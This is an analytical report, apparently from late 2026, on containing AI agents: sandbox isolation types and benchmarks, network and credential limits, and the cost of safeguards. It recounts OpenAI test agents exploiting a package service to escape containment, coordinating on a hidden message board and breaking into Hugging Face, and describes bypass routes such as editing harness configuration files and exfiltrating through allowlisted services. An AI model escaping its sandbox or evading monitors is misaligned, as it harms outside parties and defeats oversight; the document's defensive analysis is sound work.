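Self-regulation is faster than legislation. The companies signed the Accord in September and may have auditors by the new year, while nobody on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months. In 2027, the voluntary measures may be most of what the United States has at the federal level.

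But companies can withdraw a promise when it becomes expensive, and the Accord has no penalty if they do. Its deadlines are already soft. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. The president could make up for some of this by putting pressure on the companies, though his administration is close to the industry. In November Trump lobbied NVIDIA's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned over a scandal unrelated to agent safety.

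The administration has found voluntary measures insufficient at least once. In October it set up a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This instruction is still far from a statute, but it goes further than letting companies decide what to disclose.

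Self-regulation is hardest to defend when outsiders are affected. A deployer that dislikes a vendor's terms can choose another vendor. Hugging Face had no such choice, because it was not a party to OpenAI's test and had never accepted its safeguards. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that even the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Under the guidance, operators should set up a channel for reports from outsiders and coordinate with affected parties, but victims can't compel them to do either.

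Existing law gives outsiders some help, because a subpoena can compel a company to produce records without any new AI law. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents. However, a subpoena usually comes after the harm, and the records go to a prosecutor who may never publish them. It is also of little use if the company never logged the relevant actions, and so far no rule in the table specifies which actions a company must log.

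## How sandboxes isolate agents and how well they hold

Whoever controls an agent's execution layer needs a sandbox that reliably contains the agent. A policy engine can't block actions taken outside the sandbox, and even the best log won't record them. The technology for separating an agent's code from the machine it runs on predates AI agents and has been fairly reliable. The limits on network, file and credential access have caused more trouble, including in OpenAI's test environment in July 2026.

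### Five ways to separate code from its host

A program has to go through the operating system's kernel to open a file, make a connection or start another program. Each request to the kernel is a system call, and Linux has more than 300 kinds. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a flaw in how it handles one kind of call can give an attacker access to everything on that machine. The main isolation methods differ in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach.

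The lightest method is to use operating-system restrictions. The code runs as an ordinary program, but the kernel blocks some of its requests. Claude Code does this with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and OpenShell uses the same kind of restriction.

A container gives the code inside its own set of files and hides the machine's other programs, but the code still calls the host's kernel. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in runc, the software that starts containers in many agent sandboxes. A specially made container could use the flaw to reach the host's files. The flaw has since been patched by runc's developers.

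A user-space kernel runs between the agent's code and the host. Google's gVisor, for example, handles most of the agent's system calls itself, so few reach the host's kernel. An attacker would usually have to break gVisor and then find a flaw in the host as well. Anthropic uses gVisor to run the code that Claude writes in claude.ai.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Amazon's Firecracker is the best-known example. To escape, an agent that breaks the kernel must still defeat the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine, which gives a similar separation but takes longer to start.

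WebAssembly is hard to place in this order. It is a format for compiled programs, which a runtime runs inside an ordinary process. The program can use only its own block of memory and the functions the runtime gives it, so it can't reach files or the network unless a developer allows it. The runtime enforces these limits, but it is an ordinary program on the host. Most Linux tools don't run in WebAssembly unless someone has adapted them, so it suits small calculations better than a coding agent that installs packages.

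| Boundary | What the code shares with the host | What one flaw could expose | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and often the user's account | The whole machine, if the flaw is in the kernel | Claude Code, OpenShell |
| Container | The kernel | The host and its other containers | Daytona |
| User-space kernel | The host's kernel, through a narrow filter | The user-space kernel's own process | Code execution in claude.ai |
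| MicroVM | The hardware and the hypervisor | Only the virtual machine, if the flaw is in its kernel; the host, if it is in the hypervisor | E2B, Arrakis, microsandbox |
| WebAssembly | The process that runs it | That process and whatever it can access | Web browsers; Pyodide, a version of Python |

### How five sandboxes compared

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one server, each with its default settings. It covered six properties: how much of the kernel an attacker could reach, what the sandbox revealed about the host, which extra protections an operator could add, the record of published flaws, the speed of updates, and how thoroughly developers fuzz the software (feed it large amounts of malformed input to find flaws). It did not cover WebAssembly.

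The first three properties produced these counts:

| Product | Engine and type | Risky kernel features within reach (of 14) | Host details revealed (of 28 checks) | Protections the operator can't add (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker, microVM | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| microsandbox | libkrun, microVM | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor, microVM | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| gVisor | gVisor, user-space kernel | 5 | 2 | 1 |
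| Daytona | runc, container | 11 | 10 | 5 |

Past attacks have used each of the 14 kernel features. The details revealed include the host's memory size and disk serial numbers, which could help an attacker identify the machine. The last column counts protections that an operator could add only by changing the product's source code.

Daytona does worst on the last two counts. Some of this comes from sharing a kernel with the host, because the agent can also reach any known kernel flaw that the host's owner hasn't patched. But much of it comes from Daytona's choice to start its containers in a privileged mode, which turns off protections that Docker, the most widely used container software, normally applies.

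Microsandbox ties with Daytona on the count of kernel features, and Arrakis does worse than both, so this count doesn't support the paper's conclusion that every architectural measure clearly separates the types of engine. E2B does better than the other microVMs partly because Firecracker is allowed to make only 55 kinds of system call to the host, while microsandbox sets no such limit.

Even so, 11 reachable features in microsandbox are less worrying than 11 in Daytona. An attacker who can reach a feature may not be able to exploit it, and one who compromises a microVM's own kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Isolation depends on both the engine and how the company sets it up, so whether a product uses microVMs is only part of what a buyer needs to know.

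Update speed varies even more. When researchers first report a flaw privately, the engine's developers usually have a fix ready on the day they announce the flaw, but products built on the engine can take more than a year to adopt the fix. Arrakis had not changed its version of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025, and the default Firecracker version for customers who host E2B themselves was 399 days old. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not tell which version E2B's own cloud service was running. Customers of a provider-managed runtime cannot tell either, unless the vendor attests its software.

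The paper does not combine its results into a ranking, partly because a good score can reflect a lack of scrutiny. libkrun has no published flaws, but its developers don't fuzz it and no academic study has examined it, so the lack of published flaws is weak evidence that it is secure. None of the three microVM engines has continuous public fuzzing.

The study also excludes attacks through unpublished flaws and attacks on the systems that manage the sandboxes. A buyer can therefore use it to judge how much an attacker could reach from inside a sandbox, but not how often a capable agent would escape.

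### Network, file and credential limits

A virtual machine does nothing to stop an agent from emailing a customer's files to a stranger. That depends on the limits placed on the agent's access. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that the company's AI Red Team considers mandatory for coding agents:

1. **Block network connections except to known, trusted destinations.** An attacker who plants instructions in a document then has nowhere to send stolen data.
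2. **Block writing outside the workspace**, the folder where the agent does its job. Some files elsewhere on a computer run automatically, for instance when the user opens a terminal.
3. **Block writing to configuration files, wherever they are.** Even the user's approval should not let the agent change them.

A coding agent can get around its sandbox by editing its own configuration files. These files can contain commands that the harness, a trusted program, runs later, often outside the sandbox, so the agent doesn't have to break out itself. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that several recent attacks on coding agents worked this way, and that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls the weakness a "trust handoff" flaw.

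Anthropic received three reports of ways a downloaded project could run its own code through Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the project. The company fixed these flaws by making Claude Code read a project's settings only after the user has agreed.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't follow what the resulting program does. Many agents also run on platforms whose default protections are inadequate. Red Hat (2026), which sells a competing setup, points out that Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers, doesn't filter traffic by domain. Kubernetes also automatically gives each group of containers an access token, which an attacker who took over the agent could use to move through the rest of the system.

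NVIDIA's guidance recommends but doesn't require keeping credentials out of the sandbox and running the sandbox on a separate kernel. Making the first optional is somewhat reasonable, since a stolen password is less useful to an attacker who can't get it out of the sandbox. But the password's safety then depends on the network rules, which can fail in unexpected ways.

Claude Cowork's allowlist of network destinations has to include Anthropic's own servers, because the product can't work without them. A researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the network filter let the files through because their destination was on the list. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the session's own token.

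Anthropic concludes that adding an address to an allowlist grants access to every function available there. It also notes that the widely used isolation tools had been reliable, while a proxy it had written itself failed. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) adds that an approved service may have connections of its own, which an agent also gains if it takes over the service.

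### What researchers have left untested

Rashidi's review, from July 2026, covers 39 papers on execution security and sorts them into 17 categories. It identifies five gaps:

- Researchers test isolation and access control against attackers, but almost never against each other on the same benchmark.
- Studies show that many deployed policies are easy to get around, but the papers on isolation don't retest their own defences against the same attacks.
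- Some attacks change a file or a web page between the moment software checks it and the moment it acts. Researchers study these separately from attacks through MCP, although both exploit the same weakness.
- Every enforcement method assumes that whoever wrote the policy did so honestly and without mistakes.
- No paper on access control deals with agents that take harmless actions nobody asked for, which one study found in up to 17.1% of cases.

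One team collected 1,709 denylists, or lists of forbidden commands, from public projects on GitHub and had a language model look for ways around them. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass. An allowlist is safer because its author doesn't have to think of every dangerous command in advance.

Rashidi classified six papers as mainly about access control and only one as mainly about controlling outgoing network traffic. Each paper was placed in a single category, so the counts are only a rough guide to where researchers have worked. The review doesn't list the lack of work on outgoing traffic as a gap, but it probably should, because controls on outgoing traffic failed in Cowork and at OpenAI.

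### A scale for enforcement strength

Two vendors can both claim that their sandboxes block network access, even if one sandbox does so far more reliably. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a scale meant to show the difference, taken from the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a project that appeared in March 2026 and is still under community review. The article's author is the chief executive of Coder, a sandbox vendor, and so has an interest in persuading buyers that sandboxes vary in quality.

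| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An agent with open internet access |
| 1 | The program's own cooperation | A proxy setting that programs can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass but the operator can reconfigure | A filtering proxy outside the sandbox |
| 3 | The kernel, which can't undo the limit once it applies | Landlock or seccomp |
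| 4 | The absence of anything to reach | A sandbox with no network device, or a password kept outside it |

The project applies the scale to seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. It also scores how finely each control can be set, from 0 to 3. According to the blog post *agent sandbox taxonomy*, an on/off switch scores 1, an allowlist 2, and a separate policy for each resource 3.

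The difference between the lower levels matters in practice. According to an advisory in GitLab's vulnerability database, PraisonAI, an open-source tool for building agents, had a "network-isolated" mode that relied on a proxy setting, and programs that ignored the setting could still connect. A buyer reading the feature list would have expected at least level 2, but the mode provided only level 1.

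The scale is less useful for judging what an agent can do through a route the sandbox permits. Under the project's rules, a sandbox counts as dealing with data theft if its file, network and credential limits all score at least 2. Cowork would probably have met that test before Anthropic fixed the upload problem, since it ran in a virtual machine, filtered its traffic and kept the user's credentials outside.

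The scores are also uncertain. The project has rated 26 products, but the TechRadar writer notes that nearly all the ratings come from documentation instead of hands-on tests. He also criticises the project for not scoring what happens after a sandbox fails, such as how quickly someone can shut the agent down.

### When the sandbox is missing

Even a strong sandbox doesn't help if the agent runs outside it. GitLab, a code-hosting company, runs agents in automated jobs called flows. It sandboxes them with Anthropic's open-source Sandbox Runtime, which limits which files a flow can access and checks its network requests against an allowlist.

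According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a flow runs by default even if the runtime is missing or lacks the permissions it needs. GitLab prints a warning in the job's log, but the network rules stop applying, and the agent can reach anything the underlying machine can reach. GitLab's guide to checking the sandbox warns that a flow "can run fine and still be unprotected", and the owner of a job that finishes normally has no particular reason to open the log.

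Since GitLab 19.6, administrators have been able to tick a box labelled "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". The job then fails instead of running unprotected, and individual projects can't turn the requirement off. But the check only looks for a program with the right name. A project that supplies its own software image also supplies that program, so GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation there. A firewall on the machine that runs the jobs would still restrict network access.

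GitLab chose the default so that jobs keep working, and many customers would probably complain if an update made theirs fail. But an administrator who has written an allowlist then has no assurance that it is enforced. To be sure, the administrator has to tick the box and then run a flow that tries to reach a forbidden address.

An allowlist can also let an agent leak data if it includes services where anyone can open an account. GitLab's optional list of more than 100 recommended domains includes general file-storage services from Amazon and Google, so an agent could send data to a stranger's account there, much as it could in Cowork. GitLab warns of this risk and leaves the list off by default.

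### What happened at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full ability. The research model carried out most of the actions in the incident that followed. The fullest account of the incident is the technical report from OpenAI, which was also the party at fault.

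Each test ran in its own container. The environment was meant to keep agents from reaching unapproved destinations and to let OpenAI monitor their network activity. Because agents often need software packages but could not reach the internet, OpenAI gave them an internal package service that could. Many of the agents shared one credential for this service.

Agents looking for answers to the test found previously unknown flaws in the package service and gained internet access through it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the service. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

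By then OpenAI had missed several warnings, including the ones in late May and on 27 June described in the previous section. A more serious one came on 5 July. After heavy traffic from the agents crashed the package service, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through another flaw in the same service. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident detection and response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board.

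Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about a separate attack, by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Investigators following up that alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

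OpenAI made these changes, besides pausing some of its work:

- It removed the package service from the research environment.
- High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster.
- High-risk jobs may no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another service. Some can use a store of saved web pages.
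- Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and alert staff at any hour. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff had let the tests continue after earlier alerts, so the 30-minute rule may matter more, if they follow it when a test is important.

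### Bad construction or capable agents

A TechRadar writer thinks the escape is a distraction. He thinks many sandboxes are poorly built and therefore easy for agents to leave, and that a properly configured one would have made this incident very different.

Much in OpenAI's report supports him. Many agents shared a credential, and one service connected them all to the internet. OpenAI put that service back into use within two days of finding it compromised. On 19 July, agents escaped a container and reached the host machine through a Linux flaw that was already public. An update or a separate kernel might have prevented the escape.

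His scoring of the incident is weaker evidence, because he had to rely on OpenAI's public disclosures. He gave OpenAI's credential controls a 0 or 1 because stolen credentials had been used to get into Hugging Face's systems. But the agents found their first Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where no sandbox could have hidden them. The shared credential for the package service would have been a better reason for a low score.

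CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* also supports the view that well-built sandboxes can contain agents. The security firm, which advised OpenAI on the incident, says none of its own attacking agents has ever escaped its seven layers of control. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tests the firm has run, how capable the agents were, and whether they had any reason to escape.

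The agents found several previously unreported flaws in commercial software that other companies also use. Better configuration can limit the damage from such a flaw, but an operator can't patch a flaw that nobody knows about. After OpenAI closed the first routes, the agents soon found another. GitLab's description of an escape that took an hour makes the agents sound faster than they were, because by OpenAI's timeline, agents had been probing the service since early May.

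Other evidence doesn't settle whether agents can escape well-built sandboxes. Rashidi's review includes a benchmark in which leading models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately left in containers. This confirms that agents can escape bad sandboxes but is little evidence about good ones. At the 2026 hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, contestants demonstrated working attacks on the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules required ordinary use and excluded unsafe settings, so the attacks show that well-funded products have flaws too, though people found these flaws rather than agents.

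Each explanation is probably right about a different part of the incident. The agents' skill got them through the package service, while OpenAI's design and decisions let them get so far, for so long, through one compromised service. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting past each of three barriers. If the barriers are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If one shared service provides a way around all of them, the chance is close to 10%.

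The risk of an escape grows with the number of tests a lab runs. If each test has a 0.1% chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 independent tests is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance would be higher if agents shared what they learned, because one agent's discovery would help all the others.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. A lab would build a copy of OpenAI's July environment and a second environment that follows a published design. The second would have a fully updated virtual machine for each test, packages copied in beforehand, no shared credentials and two independent network controls. An outside team would confirm in advance that the second environment had no known flaws. The same models would then attempt the same tasks in both, with the same computing time and a simulated internet, so that an escape could not hurt anyone. Some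 tasks should be unsolvable, since those were the ones that led OpenAI's agents to look for another way.

If the agents escaped from the copy but not from the better environment, that would support the view that OpenAI built a bad sandbox. If they also escaped from the better one through previously unknown flaws, good construction would not be enough to contain them. The lab would also need a third environment with a planted weakness, to check whether the agents were trying to escape at all.

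It would also have to run 299 tests without an escape to show with 95% confidence that agents escape less than 1% of the time, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. It would have to wipe every shared system between tests to keep the results independent, and repeat all the tests for each more capable model, which might escape a sandbox that held earlier ones.

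## What safeguards cost in speed, and when the delay is worth it

Running hundreds of clean tests for every new model takes time, and so do most other controls. A company can let its agents work in the meantime and strengthen the controls as problems appear, or it can hold the agents back until it has shown that the controls work. The better choice depends on how much the controls slow the work, how bad a failure would be and who would bear the consequences.

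### Learning from use or waiting for proof

The main advantage of deploying early is that ordinary work exposes failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. Running those tests for months longer could still have missed the problems. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

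Delay also hurts people who would use an agent well, such as security staff who want capable models so they can find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities comparable to OpenAI's. Withholding a tool from defenders may therefore not keep similar tools from attackers for long.

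The case for waiting is that a company learns from a failure only if it notices it and acts on it, and that some damage is permanent. OpenAI's agents left their first note on the improvised message board on 12 May, and two months later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did learn from this, but part of the harm fell on Hugging Face.

A company can also use the delay to look for failures. Before OpenAI restarted its most advanced training in October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws. It had learned a similar lesson in July without looking for it.

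A company that waited until nobody could find another flaw in its safeguards might never deploy anything. OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a much lower standard than proving escape impossible. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported more weaknesses that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes.

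### Computing overhead

Most controls require little extra computing, which is the easiest of their drawbacks to measure. The table draws on Uchibeke's *Before the Tool Call* (2026), Rashidi's review and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Control | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an E2B microVM | About 150 milliseconds | Uchibeke |
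| Checking a tool call against a policy | 53 milliseconds (median of 1,000 checks) | Uchibeke |
| Filtering a browser agent's web requests (ceLLMate) | 7–15% more delay | Uchibeke |
| Isolating an agent's third-party apps from one another (IsolateGPT) | Under 30% on most queries | Rashidi |
| Saving a sandbox's state or rolling it back (DeltaBox) | Under 10 milliseconds | Rashidi |
| Monitoring a model's reasoning and actions | Roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored model uses | OpenAI |

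These figures come from different machines and tasks, and mostly from the systems' own developers, so they give a sense of scale but don't show which product is fastest. The slowdown from running a model in protected hardware, covered earlier, varies much more.

Suppose a coding agent works for an hour and makes 200 tool calls (both numbers are invented). One microVM start and 200 policy checks would add about 11 seconds, or 0.3%. Saving the sandbox's state before every call would add at most another two seconds. Start-up time matters more for a service that opens a new sandbox for each half-second calculation, because a 150-millisecond start makes each one take 30% longer.

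DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the system can restore it almost at once. These checkpoints can save more time than they take, because the agent can try things inside the sandbox without asking anyone first.

The policy check may also be worth the delay. In Uchibeke's test, attackers trying to make an agent break the rules fooled the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. A comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. But Uchibeke works for APort, the company behind the check, and a policy that restrictive may also block a good deal of legitimate work.

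Monitoring uses more computing power but doesn't make the agent wait. In OpenAI's system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and more expensive automated investigators examine anything suspicious. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A research agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first sign of a problem, even if everyone met their targets. A policy check delays each action slightly but can stop it before it happens.

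### Engineering time

Benchmarks don't measure the work of installing and maintaining controls. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, but then had to decide workload by workload what could safely resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to more secure environments. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

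Individual developers face a smaller version of the same problem, and many don't use a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, October 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently used a sandbox, seven had stopped and 35 had never used one.

Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. More complained about problems that faster microVMs would not help much with: eight said they had to set up all their tools and logins from scratch, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox.

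The survey is weak evidence about developers in general. Prasakis recruited people through his own professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and groups at Georgia Tech, where he was studying. A third of the agent users worked in security, so he thinks sandbox use is probably much lower elsewhere. But seven of the 35 people who had "never" used a sandbox said the one built into their agent was sufficient. Counting them as sandbox users raises the total to 33 of 68, just under half. The survey suggests running agents without a sandbox is common, but it can't establish that most developers do so.

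Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it, while only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. So a vendor could probably reach more of these people by turning its sandbox on by default than by making it faster. Claude Code, which 59 of the 68 used, leaves its sandbox off by default.

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to remove some of the annoyances of sandboxing. It opens the developer's current folder automatically and carries over existing logins and settings. Some of this convenience reduces safety, because the agent can change or destroy anything in that folder and can reach the internet unless someone turns the connection off. Using SideKernel is still much safer than running the agent directly on the Mac.

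### Interruptions and approval fatigue

People take far longer to decide than software takes to check a rule. If the agent with 200 tool calls asked for permission for each one, and each answer took 30 seconds (also an invented figure), the developer would spend 100 minutes approving an hour of work.

Few people would read all 200 requests carefully. Nearly every request is harmless, so saying "no" usually just delays the job, and after a while people approve requests without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The interruptions still take time but no longer provide much protection. The log also becomes less useful, because it shows that a person approved a command but not whether they understood it.

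A sandbox can solve much of this problem. The agent can work freely inside the boundary and needs to ask permission only to go outside it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. At that rate, the 200 requests would fall to 32 and the time spent on them from 100 minutes to 16, so this safeguard would speed up work. The figure comes from the product's maker, though, and it doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

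Many products don't offer this middle course. Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access and approving its actions constantly. A busy person would understandably choose unrestricted access. YoloFS, a file system proposed in the study, holds an agent's changes in a staging area and can reverse them from snapshots, so the user could review the result once instead of approving every step.

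Some actions should still require a new approval each time. Uchibeke notes that NVIDIA's security guidance recommends this for every dangerous action. That advice works only if few actions count as dangerous. A developer might read a request to send a file outside the company if one arrives each day, but not if one arrives every few minutes.

Automatic monitors can interrupt work too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops. If a monitor wrongly flagged one action in 1,000 (an invented rate), a task with 500 actions would have a 39% chance of at least one needless interruption. Frequent checkpoints would let the agent resume without losing hours of work.

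### Paused training and delayed releases

OpenAI's delays in 2026 were far longer than any of these interruptions. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (This kind of training rewards a model for good results on the tasks it tries.) It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

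The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, partly because the model might have had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading lab delaying a model specifically over cybersecurity concerns.

OpenAI used some of the time for testing. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is encouraging for Astra, but it doesn't show that the environment could contain a model that tried to attack those systems.

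About three weeks after the largest run restarted, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. By then it had moved its research models into offline environments, as *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains.

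Nobody has published the full cost of these delays. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time, the delay to OpenAI's products and everything Hugging Face spent.

Much of this disruption came from a failed safeguard, although people often attribute it to safety measures. OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the July tests. If its current system would have raised an alarm as early as the company claims, using around 20% more computing on those tests might have saved it weeks of disruption. But the company improved the system with the incident in mind, and a monitor will naturally do well on an attack its designers have already studied.

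Some safeguards would have caused even less delay. OpenAI found that the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. The July tests used neither, so the sandbox had to contain the model without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers rely on.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when a control is worth the delay it causes, and why a company may still refuse to adopt it.

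Suppose a control costs a deployer $200,000 a year. Without the control, there is a 2% chance each year of an incident that causes $20 million of damage. With it, the chance is 0.5%. The expected yearly loss is the chance of an incident multiplied by the damage:

- without the control, 0.02 × $20 million = $400,000
- with the control, 0.005 × $20 million = $100,000

The control therefore saves an expected $300,000 a year. That is $100,000 more than it costs, so a deployer that bore all the damage should buy it.

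Now suppose that three quarters of the damage falls on outsiders, such as customers whose data leaks or a company that the agent attacks. The deployer's own share is $5 million, so the control saves it only 0.015 × $5 million, or $75,000. Because the control costs $200,000, the deployer declines it. The outsiders, who were not consulted, go without protection worth $225,000 a year to them.

In general, a deployer that considers only its own losses will buy the control when

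*s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*

Here *s* is the share of the damage that the deployer bears, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of an incident without and with the control, *L* is the total damage and *c* is the cost. In this example, the deployer buys the control only if it bears more than two thirds of the damage.

A law that made deployers pay for the harm they cause would raise *s*, but only up to a point. A start-up with $3 million can lose at most $3 million, even if the damages are $20 million, so the control is worth at most $45,000 to it, however strict the law is. Compulsory insurance could help if the premium depended on the company's controls.

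A control can also cost more than it saves. If this one slowed the deployer's work enough to cost another $150,000 a year, its total cost would be $350,000. That is more than it saves everyone combined, so the deployer would be right to look for something cheaper.

### Matching the control to the harm

The formula implies that controls should get stricter as actions become harder to reverse and affect more people or systems, because both increase the damage. If outsiders bear most of the harm, the deployer has too little reason to choose a strict enough control, so someone else should set the minimum.

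| What the agent does | Can someone undo it? | How far it reaches | Who bears most of the harm | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a copy of a project in a sandbox | Yes, from a checkpoint | One workspace | The deployer | No approval for each step; one review at the end |
| Places orders or changes a live system | Often, at some cost | The deployer and its customers | Mostly the deployer | An automatic policy check, with a person approving large or unusual actions |
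| Sends confidential data outside | No | Anyone who receives it | Often customers | Blocked by default; fresh approval for each exception |
| Tests advanced hacking skills | Often not | Any system it can reach | Possibly strangers | No internet access, live monitoring, and no start until outsiders have tested the isolation |

Under this rule, early deployment makes sense for the agent that edits a copy of a project, because its mistakes do little damage and the deployer can learn from them. The hacking test should wait, because a lab can't learn safely from failures that damage another company.

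A checkpoint doesn't move every action into the top row. DeltaBox can restore the files in a sandbox, but it can't recall an email that the agent has already sent. The grade also has to reflect not only what an agent's task requires but also what the agent could reach if something went wrong, as it did with OpenAI's package service.

OpenAI already adjusts the strictness of its controls to some extent, based on a model's abilities and where it runs. It requires the strictest security for work involving Astra or cyber security, and monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes different controls for research, internal use and public release. But OpenAI still sets its own minimum controls, even for tests that could harm outsiders.

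### When nobody knows the probabilities

One objection is that nobody knows whether the chance of an incident is 2% or 0.2%. AI agents are new, companies don't report every failure, and each new model may behave differently from the last. In the worked example, an initial chance of 1% instead of 2% would cut the control's value from $300,000 to $100,000, and it would no longer be worth buying.

Dividing a control's cost by the damage from the incident it is meant to prevent gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify it. For a $200,000 control and a $20 million incident, that is one percentage point a year. The deployer can then ask whether the control is likely to reduce the risk by more than that, which is easier than estimating the probability of an incident with and without the control. Past incidents, near misses and red-team attempts to break the system all give some evidence.

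This works less well for very large harms. If an incident could cause $20 billion of damage, reducing its probability by one in 100,000 would justify the same control, but no realistic number of tests could measure so small a change. People could therefore justify almost any control, or reject them all, depending on how seriously they take the risk of a large enough disaster.

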